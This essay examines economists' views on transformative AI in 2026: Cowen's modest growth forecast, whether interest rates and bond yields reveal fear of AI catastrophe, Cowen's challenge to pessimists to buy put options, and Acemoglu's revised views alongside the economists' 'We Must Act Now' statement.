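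He also came to think that AI would change economics itself. In March 2026 he released a short book, *The Marginal Revolution: Rise and Decline, and the Pending AI Revolution*. Marginalism explains choices by comparing the cost and benefit of a little more of something. Jones's planner is a marginalist, because he runs the machine until the cost of another year equals its benefit. RealClearBooks' *AI Is Exposing The Limits Of Economics* (2026) calls the book "a love letter that doubles as an elegy". In the last chapter, Cowen discusses why marginalism will dwindle and what will replace it. *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026) describes him there as lamenting that the intuitions marginalism gave economists no longer seem to work.

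This is a little inconsistent with his position in 2023, when he criticized people worried about AI risk for not arguing as economists do. If economists' intuitions are failing them even on familiar subjects, his two simple ideas about pleasing AIs and contracts also deserve less trust.

### Half a percentage point

Cowen thinks AGI has arrived, but he expects little economic growth from it. In a talk in New York in May, he forecast that AI would raise American growth from 2% to 2.5% a year, compared with the 20% or 40% that some people in Silicon Valley predict (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*).

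Cowen expects society to adopt AI slowly because 40 to 50% of the economy, including government, universities, healthcare and non-profits, will be "very slow to adjust". In his own profession, he said, professors complain that students cheat with AI, even though the students won't be doing those tasks in two or three years anyway. A summary of his talk, *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), calls such obstacles "human bottlenecks". It also lists running experiments and gathering data for AI as two big new kinds of job, which implies that AI will still be slowed by the need for people to find things out in the physical world.

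The slow sectors can't explain the forecast by themselves. If half the economy grows at 2% and the total grows at 2.5%, the other half must grow at only 3%. If that other half grew at 20%, total growth would start at 11% and fall to 2.5% only after the fast sectors' products had become so cheap that they made up less than 3% of spending. Something like this happened to farming, but it took generations. So Cowen must also expect AI to have a fairly small effect on the businesses that adopt it readily, at least for some time.

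Even an extra half a percentage point of annual growth would make the United States about 22% richer after 40 years than it would otherwise be, and Cowen thinks it could keep the $39 trillion national debt manageable.

Growth at Cowen's rate of 2.5% is a poor reason to risk extinction, however. When that rate replaces 10% in the working-paper version of Jones's second model, with a curvature of 2, the acceptable risk of extinction falls from 4.9% to about 0.8%. Better health could justify a larger risk. If AI also doubled life expectancy, the cut-off would be about 26% even with Cowen's growth rate. Cowen expects people to "live much longer", so on Jones's reasoning the case for going ahead with AI depends much more on medicine than on GDP.

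Cowen's growth forecast doesn't show that the risk is small. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI slows growth, but it doesn't stop someone from using AI to design a pathogen. Slow institutions offer more protection against a gradual loss of control, because people stay in charge of the decisions they haven't handed over to AI.

Cowen himself worries about status and morale. He told the New York audience that lawyers, consultants and finance partners would lose status, and that people feel a loss of status more strongly than a gain. He also said people would feel "disoriented and sometimes demoralized" on the way to a much better world. He had warned of the same disorientation in 2023.

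### Still against the brakes

Cowen's view on slowing AI has hardly changed. In March 2026 The Free Press ran his column "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", with a summary saying that the government may be tempted to slow AI but America's enemies won't. He had made the same argument about China three years earlier, when AI systems were far weaker.

In August, Cowen wrote in The Free Press that a friend had asked him what could stop AI or slow it significantly. He answered, "Not much." He acknowledged that there might be a bubble and that one or more of the big AI companies might go bankrupt. Situational Awareness, an AI-oriented hedge fund, had just lost $35 billion in two weeks. But Amazon and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash, and people kept building homes after the housing crash, so he expected AI models to keep improving whatever happened to investors. Someone could accept this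 prediction and still want AI to slow down.

In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, published on September 10, Yglesias (2026) reports that Cowen was by then challenging people worried about AI doom to make forecasts that an investor could use. Two days later, Dario Amodei called for the leading companies to slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quotes him as saying that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if spent on alignment. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported him.

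Cowen wrote his March and August columns before that appeal, and they don't address a proposal of this kind. Amodei wasn't asking for a halt, and the proposal resembles the middle course that Aschenbrenner had recommended in 2023. The request came from the people running the competing companies, which weakens the argument that American companies can't hold back because their American competitors won't. But Cowen's argument was always about China, and none of the four men runs a Chinese company.

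## Do financial markets show that the fear is mistaken?

Two months before Tyler Cowen's essay on existential risk, his blog shared an argument that does not depend on a theory of how AI will behave. Marginal Revolution's *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023) attributed it to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who were at Stanford, MIT and Oxford, and called them "all favorite thinkers of mine". They argued that people who expect very powerful AI soon predict either enormous wealth or extinction, and that both prospects give people less reason to save. If investors believed such predictions, governments would have to offer high interest rates to borrow for 30 years. Long-term rates were low in January 2023, which suggested that investors did not believe them.

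### Why both wealth and extinction should raise interest rates

In standard theory, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) follows a simple rule:

$$r = \rho + \gamma g + \delta$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate and $\rho$ is impatience, the extra weight people give to the present simply because it is the present. The growth they expect in their consumption is $g$. As in Jones's models, $\gamma$ is the curvature of utility and $\delta$ is the yearly hazard of extinction. (Chow and colleagues count $\delta$ as part of $\rho$ and use a different letter for $\gamma$.)

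People who expect to be richer later will value an extra dollar less then than they would now, so they want a higher return for saving it. The term $\gamma g$ captures this. The last term is the extra return they want because they might die before they can spend their savings.

If impatience is 1%, $\gamma$ is 1 and people expect growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. A yearly extinction hazard of 2% raises it to 5%. With no hazard, expected growth of 10% raises it to 11%, or to 21% if $\gamma$ is 2.

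The rule assumes that people know what is coming. To allow for uncertainty, Chow and colleagues built a small model around Ajeya Cotra's forecasts. They gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, then rising in steps to 4%, and assumed that it would kill everyone in 15% of cases and otherwise raise growth to 30% a year. On these assumptions, the 30-year real interest rate should have been 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if nobody expected transformative AI. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. With a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027, the modelled rate is 13 percentage points higher than without transformative AI. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were decisively rejecting timelines that short.

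When they also raised the share of cases in which AI kills everyone from 0% to 100%, the predicted interest rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. A bond pays a fixed sum, which is of little use to someone a thousand times richer and no use to someone dead. Interest rates are therefore evidence of whether investors expect AI to transform the world soon, but almost no evidence of whether they expect it to go well.

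Financial markets are also a poor way to detect a modest risk. By the rule, a 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over 30 years adds only about 0.35 percentage points to the interest rate, and a 1% chance adds 0.03. American 30-year real rates rose by two percentage points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Jones thinks a 1% risk is enough to justify a great deal of spending, but a risk of that size would be too small to detect in bond yields.

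Fear of a disaster that left survivors could push interest rates down, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge. If AI killed a tenth of humanity or wrecked the economy, the survivors would badly need their savings, so people who feared such an event could save more. Because catastrophic AI risk includes both extinction and disasters with survivors, growing fear of it could move yields in either direction.

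### What yields have done since 2022

The usual measure of the long-term real rate is the yield on Treasury inflation-protected securities (TIPS), US government bonds whose payments rise with prices. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) reports that the yield at the 20 August auction was the highest in nearly 25 years. Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026) puts the yield at 3.05% in mid-July, below the peak of 4.40% reached between 1998 and 2001.

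The 30-year rate has risen by about 1.4 percentage points since the end of 2022. In Chow and colleagues' model, increasing the chance of transformative AI by 2043 from zero to 20% raises that rate by 1.1 points. The rise could therefore mean that investors now think transformative AI is more likely, but the comparison alone doesn't show this.

But yields can rise for many reasons. Tipswatch attributes this year's increase mostly to an inflation shock. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) points to jumps after "Liberation Day", when Donald Trump announced sweeping tariffs, and after the start of the US war with Iran. Halperin doesn't claim that the rise vindicates him. In a March interview, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he called a 30-year real rate of 2.75% high but within historical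 norms, and thought monetary policy probably explained most of the increase since the pandemic. He also thought technology companies were probably pushing rates up by borrowing so much to build data centres. That would be an effect of AI, but it doesn't require savers to expect AI to make them rich or kill them.

Halperin thinks interest rates can be used to rule out growth of 10% or 30% in the near future, but not to distinguish 5% growth from 2 or 3%. He considers a dramatic acceleration quite possible in 20 years or so. His method therefore supports Cowen's modest growth forecast against the boldest predictions from Silicon Valley, but is much less informative about the longer run.

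Chow and colleagues suggested that anyone who disagreed with the market should bet on rates rising, for example by shorting a fund of long-term TIPS. Such a fund loses about 20% of its price for every percentage point that yields rise, so since the end of 2022 it should have lost roughly a quarter, before counting interest and inflation payments. The bet has made money so far, but apparently because of inflation, tariffs and a war, so the profits are poor evidence that anybody was right about AI.

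### How well the rule fits the past

Cowen's "Third Law" is that all propositions about real interest rates are wrong. Chow and colleagues attributed this to bad measurement, because most researchers had estimated real rates by subtracting a guess at expected inflation from ordinary bond yields. They instead used inflation-linked bonds, with data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada going back to 1985 at the earliest. Higher real yields tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They admitted that the evidence was rough, since the periods overlap, the four economies move together, and they had done no formal statistical tests.

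The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, November 2023), added professional forecasts of inflation from 89 countries and used surges in valuable patents as a source of changes in expected growth. It again found that higher expected growth went with higher real interest rates. Earlier studies using other measures had found a weak or negative relationship, so the question is not settled. No large economy has sustained growth of 30% a year, so applying the rule to explosive global growth relies on theory.

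The other half of the argument can't be checked against past extinctions, so Chow and colleagues looked at people whose own life expectancy had changed. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and invested more in education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life considerably, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. So people do invest less when they expect to die sooner. But a genetic test result is much harder to ignore than a probability that experts argue about, and these studies can't show that investors would react to such a probability in the same way.

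### How bonds react to new AI models

A more direct test is to watch bond yields when AI companies release new models. If investors think AI will bring either explosive growth or extinction, an impressive release should push yields up.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found the opposite in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*. In the July 2026 version, they examine 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on Treasury bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. To test whether this could be chance, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, movements as large as the real ones occurred about 4% of the time using 15 trading days either side of each date, and 13% of the time using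 30.

They then divided the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Around 17 of the releases, the typical forecast for AGI's arrival moved earlier, and nearly all the fall in yields came around those dates. Around the other 13, the forecast moved later, and yields showed no clear change.

An earlier version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), interpreted falling yields as a sign that investors had come to expect less growth, fear extinction less, or both. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), which covered the research that September, answered its title question "No". By 2026 Andrews and Farboodi leaned towards yes, because news about AI was moving the prices of bonds with no direct connection to AI.

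Taken literally, the simple rule implies effects that are hard to believe. With $\gamma$ set to 2, each release would have lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by twice as much. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of yearly probability. For the probability to fall that far, investors must have believed around the launch of ChatGPT that the chance was at least 2.93% a year, or nearly 60% over three decades. But the 30-year real rate was then 1.6%, lower than a yearly chance of that size would require by itself.

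Andrews and Farboodi also test whether extinction risk alone could explain the changes in bond prices. Extinction would make an ordinary Treasury bond and a TIPS bond due on the same day equally worthless, so a change in its probability should alter both prices in the same proportion. But the ordinary bonds gained value relative to TIPS at longer maturities, so something else must have changed as well, perhaps expected inflation.

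Economists have offered several explanations in which good news about AI lowers interest rates. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The gains go to people who own risky assets, while the people who set the price of safe bonds may be workers who expect to earn less and want to save. Another reasonable model, from a year earlier (Maresca, 2025), points in the opposite direction. In it, households race to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, and rates could rise well in advance.

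Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron also doubt, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, that falling yields mean lower hopes for growth. They argue that growth from AI would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, which would lower their yields. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this in the price of insurance against an American default, which mostly moved normally around the releases. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raised a more basic difficulty, that "economic growth" is not a single thing. If AI produces goods that don't exist yet, such as a cure for ageing, a dollar saved now might buy something worth waiting for. Philip Trammell's objection to Jones's ceiling on well-being rests on the same idea.

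The finding itself may also be fragile. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) extended the study to 47 releases, about half of them open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the closed releases and rose by about 0.1 points around the open ones, and the average change across all releases was close to zero. The paper also did not find that yields moved differently when forecasters predicted an earlier date for AGI. Open and closed models use much the same technology, so investors may be reacting to who will profit from it, or the release dates may coincide with other news. Until someone explains why the direction of the effect depends on the type of licence, these studies are a weak guide to how much investors fear AI.

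### Cowen's challenge to the pessimists

In a November 2023 column for Bloomberg, which Advisor Perspectives republished, Cowen wrote that the risk of doom "does not show up in market prices". He noted that risk premiums, the extra returns investors demand for holding risky assets, were not especially high. He also argued that if AI is going to end the world, share prices will probably fall and swing wildly beforehand, and anyone who sees this coming can bet on it. He had asked pessimists whether they had changed their investments to match their beliefs, and they almost always said no.

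Cowen later published a list of the replies he gets, most of which he considers wrong on reflection. Some said they had already made money on shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Others said they didn't know when the world would end, expected it to end too suddenly for anyone to profit, or asked what use money would be if it did. Cowen left readers to work out the mistakes themselves, with a chatbot's help if necessary.

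Cowen was more specific in August 2026. Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* quotes the writer Tom Chivers, who thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously but might kill everyone. Shorting the market would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. Cowen answered that Chivers could keep his shares and also buy put options. A put gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price until a certain date. If that price is far below today's, the put is cheap and pays only in a crash. Cowen suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on them. He claimed that many bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, include periods of great alarm when the puts would pay off, well before everyone died.

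This is a good answer to half of what Chivers said. Somebody who expects a boom but fears a crash can own both shares and put options, just as a homeowner who expects no fire can still buy insurance. Whether the puts are worth their price depends on how likely a catastrophe is and what happens before it.

Suppose $5,000 buys puts that would be worth $250,000 if the market collapsed within a year. On average, they break even if the chance of a collapse is 2%. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% over the next 20 years would add about half a percentage point a year to the ordinary risk of a crash. Sellers of puts usually charge more than the expected payout, so this buyer could easily lose money on average. Scott Alexander's 33%, spread over the same period, would add about 2 points a year, which makes the puts look like a bargain as long as the market crashes before the catastrophe.

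Share prices would probably fall before the catastrophe if someone used AI to make a pathogen. They fell sharply in February 2020 as Covid-19 spread, and survivors of a worse pandemic would still need money. Prices would not fall first if a system took control suddenly, as Eliezer Yudkowsky has long expected. A gradual loss of control is harder to judge, because companies run by machines could keep making record profits while people lost their say over them. Cowen's claim is therefore easier to accept where he says "many" than where he says "almost all".

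### Would the winnings be any use?

A commenter on the original essay by Chow and colleagues wrote that a successful bettor would have "8-figure assets but 3 years left of (normal) life". That outcome has some value, but it is much less attractive than the same fortune with 40 years to spend it.

Chow and colleagues proposed getting round this by borrowing money and spending it now, either on oneself or on a cause such as AI safety. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, a $10 loan at zero interest costs them only $5 on average, even if other investors never come to agree with them. The calculation is correct, but there is still a 50% chance that the borrower survives and has to repay the whole $10. Ordinary people also can't borrow at the rates governments pay. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.5% a year would gain from borrowing only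 if their bank's interest rate were at most half a percentage point above the highest rate they would accept in a world without AI.

Shorting bonds or shares carries another risk, because it pays only if other people change their minds. A bettor could be right about AI and still run out of money while waiting. If each potential bettor expects the others to stay out, the price may never move. Another commenter doubted that traders had any probability of transformative AI in mind, in which case prices can't reflect one. Someone else replied that plenty of people at the trading firm Jane Street read LessWrong, and was told that the firm doesn't make bets on interest rates that take years to pay off.

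The idea that traders had not thought about AI was easier to believe in 2023 than it is now. In February 2026 an essay by Citrini spread widely, and share prices fell at about the same time. The essay described an imagined economy of 2028 in which AI had replaced office workers and demand had collapsed. David Beckworth, who interviewed Halperin for the Mercatus Center, claimed only that the timing fitted. Halperin took the episode as a sign of how far ahead investors look. The essay was about lost jobs rather than extinction, but it is hard to argue that Wall Street has never considered a bad outcome from AI.

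### Why worriers own AI shares

Yglesias gave a simpler explanation of why people worried about AI don't short the market. They believe that AI will become extremely powerful and that it might then kill everyone, and for an investor the first belief matters more. They had mostly given him optimistic advice, such as to buy Nvidia shares or take a job at Anthropic and be paid partly in stock. Some recommended options that pay if the whole market rises rapidly. Yglesias found it a little embarrassing for the worriers that they invest so much like AI enthusiasts, but he thought the real opposite of their position was the belief that AI is a bubble.

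He is right about why they aren't short overall. But Cowen had already dismissed this kind of evidence, because people who own shares earn a normal return even if their theory is completely wrong, whereas a wrong bet against the market is costly. Cowen would also say that owning Nvidia is no reason not to buy puts.

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, went further and argued that a pessimist should expect today's share prices. He says a "doomer" valuation of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, comes to 20 times the coming year's profits, which matches the market price. He used a discounted cash flow model, which adds up all future profits but gives less weight to those further in the future.

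A pessimist could easily get such a number. If companies pay out all their profits, a share is worth next year's profit divided by the gap between the return investors require and the growth rate of profits. With a required return of 7% and growth of 2%, the gap is 5% and the price is 20 times next year's profit. If a 5% yearly chance of extinction raises the required return to 12%, and AI raises growth to 7%, the gap is still 5% and the price doesn't change.

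But this leaves out the effect of faster growth on interest rates. By the rule at the start, with $\gamma$ equal to 1, five more points of growth raise the real interest rate by five points, on top of the five points for extinction. The required return becomes 17%, the gap is 10%, and the share is worth only 10 times profits. On these assumptions the real interest rate should be 13%, but it is about 3%. Shapira's episode has a chapter titled "Interest Rates: Where Cowen Has Me", which suggests that he sees the difficulty. Good news about AI can raise or lower share prices depending on how strongly interest rates respond, so an ordinary-looking stock market is compatible with very different beliefs. Chow and colleagues preferred bonds to shares for a similar reason.

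### What a portfolio can prove

Bond yields combine the judgements of many people with money at stake, so they are evidence, though imperfect, about the risk itself. The investments of a few hundred worried people are evidence only about whether those people mean what they say. Cowen turns from the risk to the worriers' sincerity at the end of "Mistakes in financial economics", where he suggests that they don't buy puts because deep down they sense that AI "really won't be that bad after all".

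Worried people may also put off buying options just as people who know they will die put off making a will, and options are less familiar than wills. A few worriers have done more or less what Cowen asks. Chow and colleagues mention that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, wrote publicly that he had bet against 30-year government bonds. Others have given their careers to the problem, which can cost them far more than $5,000 a year. A career at an AI company is weaker evidence of fear, though, because it has also paid extremely well.

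Cowen's challenge works best against someone who thinks catastrophe is likely and expects it to unfold in public over months or years. That person should probably own some puts or be able to explain why not. The challenge has little force against Jones. A 1% risk from AI over 20 years adds about 0.05 percentage points to the yearly chance of a crash, which is far too little to make puts worth buying. But a programme that removed much of that risk for everyone could still justify a great deal of public spending.

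## What did doubters of AI's power change their minds about?

Jones, Korinek and Cowen all expect AI to become very powerful, whatever they think it will do to people. Daron Acemoglu is the best-known economist to have argued that it won't. In 2024 he calculated that AI would add less than 1% to American productivity over ten years. Later that year he shared the Nobel prize with Simon Johnson and James Robinson for work on how institutions make countries rich or poor.

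In July 2026 he signed a public statement saying that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, but he has hardly changed his productivity forecast. He now thinks that the models are better than he expected and that serious job losses are more likely. He still rejects the fear that AI will wipe out humanity.

### A short formula and a small answer

Acemoglu set out his calculation in "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI". It concerns total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. If a new technology makes some tasks cheaper, then to a good approximation

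$$\text{productivity gain} = \text{share of tasks affected} \times \text{average cost saving}$$

where each task counts in proportion to its share of GDP.

For the share of tasks, he started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of the work Americans do, and another that automating 23% of that work would pay for itself within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6%. For the saving, early experiments with AI tools had found that they cut labour costs by about 27%. Labour makes up only a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%. The answer is

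$$4.6\% \times 14.4\% \approx 0.66\%$$

over the whole decade, or less than 0.07% a year.

Acemoglu thought even this estimate was too high, because the experiments used tasks where it is easy to tell a good result from a bad one. Allowing for harder tasks lowered his estimate of the productivity gain to less than 0.53%, according to Infobae's *El Nobel de Economía, Daron Acemoglu, no cree los empleados sean reemplazados* (2026). GDP would rise by more than productivity because companies would also invest. Greenspun (2025) quotes a forecast from MIT Technology Review that GDP would rise by 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years.

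The share of tasks is small partly because a job usually consists of several different activities. In Acemoglu's example, a program that processes X-ray images does only part of an X-ray technician's job, because the technician also takes medical histories, organises records and talks to other staff.

Modest changes to these inputs don't produce a boom. Even if it were profitable to automate the full 20% of tasks, the gain would be only 2.9%. Cowen thinks AI will add at least half a percentage point a year, which comes to about 5% over a decade. If AI saved as much per task as Acemoglu assumes, it would have to take on more than a third of all tasks to achieve that. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, quotes Acemoglu as saying in June that huge gains would need "something close to AGI", which he doubts is near.

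The formula works well for small changes, but the 0.66% includes only savings on things people already do. It leaves out new products and faster scientific discovery, which drives the explosive growth in Jones's chapter with Aghion. The economist Noah Smith has accused Acemoglu of arbitrarily assuming away parts of his own model. Acemoglu's figure is a sensible forecast if AI remains office software that improves slowly, but a poor one if it starts doing research.

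Economists who expect small benefits from AI, as Acemoglu does, also have reason to be cautious, and should accept less danger than those who share Silicon Valley's expectations. In Jones's model, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, so a permanent 1.5% rise in consumption would justify a one-time extinction risk of only about 0.25%.

### What he has revised

Cowen interviewed Acemoglu on 15 July 2026, two days after the statement came out, for Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026). Cowen asked whether Anthropic's growth and the pace of new models had changed Acemoglu's estimates. Acemoglu said the models had advanced faster than he expected when he wrote the paper, but the applications businesses need had developed "pretty sluggishly". He said he would revise his estimate "up a little bit, but not radically".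 He added that it would be a game-changer if AI agents helped produce many applications that small and medium-sized firms could buy off the shelf within two or three years.

His public figures have barely moved. In June he still gave Lichtenberg 0.55% for productivity and about 5% for the share of tasks. In October Business Today's *AI won't take your job anytime soon* quoted his ten-year estimates as about 5% of jobs and 1.5% of GDP, and he called the 5% "no more than a guesstimate". He is being slightly more sceptical each time he repeats the same ten-year forecast, because the decade now ends in 2036 rather than 2034.

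In a July essay, "Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right", published in Chinese by Huxiu as *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), he explained why he expects delay. The dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking had 95% accuracy in 1997, but consumers got little out of speech recognition for the next 20 years because of takeovers, a poor fit with the market and compatibility problems. Anthropic's revenue, which Cowen had cited, suggests that customers are not waiting that long this time, but they may be paying for AI without yet gaining much from it.

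Acemoglu has changed his mind more about what the models can do. *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him in August as saying that only someone with their "head in the sand" could still call AI a stochastic parrot, a machine that strings plausible words together without understanding them. He admired the mathematical proofs that AI systems were producing. He still thought people had to do "a lot of detailed babysitting", and he saw little evidence of wide adoption outside coding.

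He has also become more worried about jobs. In May he said that replacing employees with AI was a losing proposition for companies and that the evidence did not support predictions of mass job destruction. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that by July recent advances had made him more worried about near-term disruption. DonanımHaber's *Nobel ödüllü ekonomistlerden kritik uyarı* describes the same shift and adds that he still doubted change would come as fast as Silicon Valley predicts. Employment data can't have changed his mind, because he said in August that the number of customer service jobs had hardly changed.

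### Fearing harm without expecting superintelligence

Most of Acemoglu's fears are political. In June he said that revolutions had followed wherever 30 or 40% of graduates could not find work. In August he said that liberal democracy could not survive if 50 to 70% of people were jobless and felt dispensable. He also worries that large language models concentrate knowledge and power. When Cowen argued that cheap open models would prevent this, Acemoglu said there was roughly a 30% chance that the companies making the biggest models would not capture most of the profit, and said he was making the number up.

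These fears don't depend on AI escaping human control, but some of them are hard to reconcile with his forecast. An AI that can take over 5% of work in ten years will not leave half the population jobless, so he must either think there is a real chance his forecast is wrong or be looking further ahead. He did tell Cowen that the future was much more uncertain than usual.

Acemoglu comes closest to writing about catastrophe in a 2023 paper with Todd Lensman, "Regulating Transformative Technologies". They ask how fast a society should adopt a technology that raises productivity but may turn out to be very harmful. People discover the danger only over time, once the technology exists, and by then some industries may be unable to give it up. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should start slowly and speed up as years pass without a disaster, since each such year makes it more likely that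 the technology is safe.

They also find that faster growth in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that starting to use a technology this year instead of next would gain $100 million, and that waiting a year would reveal whether it is harmful. If it is harmful and people already depend on it, it does $100 million of net damage next year, and the annual damage then grows with the technology forever. With a discount rate of 5% and growth of 2%, the total damage is worth $100 million divided by 0.03, or about $3.3 billion today, so starting this year is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 3%. With growth of 4%, the damage is worth $10 billion, and the chance of harm has to be below 1%. Faster growth increases the potential damage but not the benefit of starting a year early.

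The case for waiting assumes that the damage grows with the technology's output and is hard to undo. A society that could switch a harmful system off would have much less reason to wait. If people can learn about the danger only by using the technology, they would learn nothing under a complete ban, so early use in places where mistakes do little harm would still make sense.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private companies go too fast because other people bear part of the damage, as in Korinek and Balwit's argument about externalities. A uniform rule for all industries helps, but it generally can't produce the best outcome because the possible damage varies by industry. These results don't depend on superintelligence, or even on a machine with goals. Like Jones, Acemoglu and Lensman assume the danger, so they can't show how large it is. But their result weakens Aschenbrenner's case for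 hurrying through a dangerous period, because in their model people learn by waiting.

By October 2026 Acemoglu was writing directly about misaligned machines. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) reprints questions he had posted online, the first being whether the problem is "superintelligence or distorted intelligence". Acemoglu argues that people mistake autonomous, goal-driven behaviour for intelligence, though plants and insects have it too. He thinks AI companies may be creating something distorted as they chase impressive capabilities. He accepts that current models act in ways misaligned with human objectives, but asks which humans and whose objectives. This is a real step towards the people who warn about loss of control. He rejects their word for what is being built, but a system can do a great deal of damage without being intelligent in his sense.

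### "We Must Act Now"

The statement that Acemoglu signed was organised by Korinek, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, and Tom Cunningham of METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced it on 13 July with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates, though Reuters' *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action on AI's economic* (2026) counted 15. Within days the number of signatories was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*.

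The statement is four sentences long. Its signatories agree that AI may become much more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more, and much faster, than the Industrial Revolution did. They mention large-scale job displacement as a risk and big gains in living standards as an opportunity. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and to build institutions that "steer AI in a direction that complements humans".

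The statement contains nothing about extinction, misuse or loss of control, and no request for a slowdown. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare for AI's* notes that its main claims are qualified with "may" and "could" and that it proposes no specific policies. Silicon Canals adds that it has no forecast of employment and no estimate of how people would share the gains. Acemoglu could therefore sign it without changing his forecast, since someone who expects 1.5% can still believe that something much larger may happen.

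In a post that Smith quotes in his newsletter, Noahpinion, Acemoglu says he didn't feel he could sign the initial version and helped revise it after the organisers approached him, though he doesn't say which words he changed. His most important reason for signing was the ending, about steering AI to complement people, which he says he has advocated for more than a decade. Smith guesses that the organisers added that part to win his signature.

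Acemoglu wants to steer AI toward helping workers do new or harder things, for example with a tool that warns teachers which pupils are likely to struggle. He objects to the direction of AI development, and regards the pursuit of AGI as "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". When he, Johnson and David Autor, another MIT economist, presented their plan for pro-worker AI in February, Broadband Breakfast's *MIT Professors Argue for ‘Pro Worker-AI’ Plan In New Paper* (2026) quoted Autor as saying "We are not advocating for slowing things down". Acemoglu's paper with Lensman gives a reason to slow down wherever the possible damage is large and permanent, and that reason would still apply if AI were steered toward helping workers.

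### How it differs from the earlier statements

Two earlier signed public statements dealt with much graver dangers. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) was one sentence about extinction. In October 2025, more than 29,000 people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, Turning Point USA reported.

| Date | What the signatories endorsed | Some of the signatories |
|---|---|---|
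| May 2023 | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war | Computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; company heads Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis |
| October 2025 | "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it is safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" | Hinton and Bengio; entrepreneurs Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson; former US officials Mike Mullen and Susan Rice |
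| July 2026 | "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years"; it could displace many jobs, and people must build institutions to steer it | Economists Acemoglu, Johnson, Cowen, Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek, Cunningham, Michael Spence, Paul Krugman, Joseph Stiglitz, Ben Bernanke, Jason Furman and Gita Gopinath; also Bengio |

Only the 2026 statement was a project of economists. It covers power and disruption, while the 2023 sentence is about catastrophe. The 2025 text is harder to classify because someone might want to prohibit superintelligence because they fear for jobs or democracy, or because they fear extinction.

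Bengio signed all three. In his comment on the 2026 statement, quoted in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), he spoke of democratic choices and the danger of leaving most citizens behind. The comment gives no sign that he also fears extinction.

### The objections to steering

John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution gave the angriest response, writing "You must be kidding" on X. He objected that the signatories admit they don't know what AI will do but still want policymakers to steer it. He was glad nobody had steered the steam engine, and thought the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Axios set these remarks beside a post in which Acemoglu explained why he signed and called steering AI a first priority. The post doesn't resolve Cochrane's doubt about how much governments can know.

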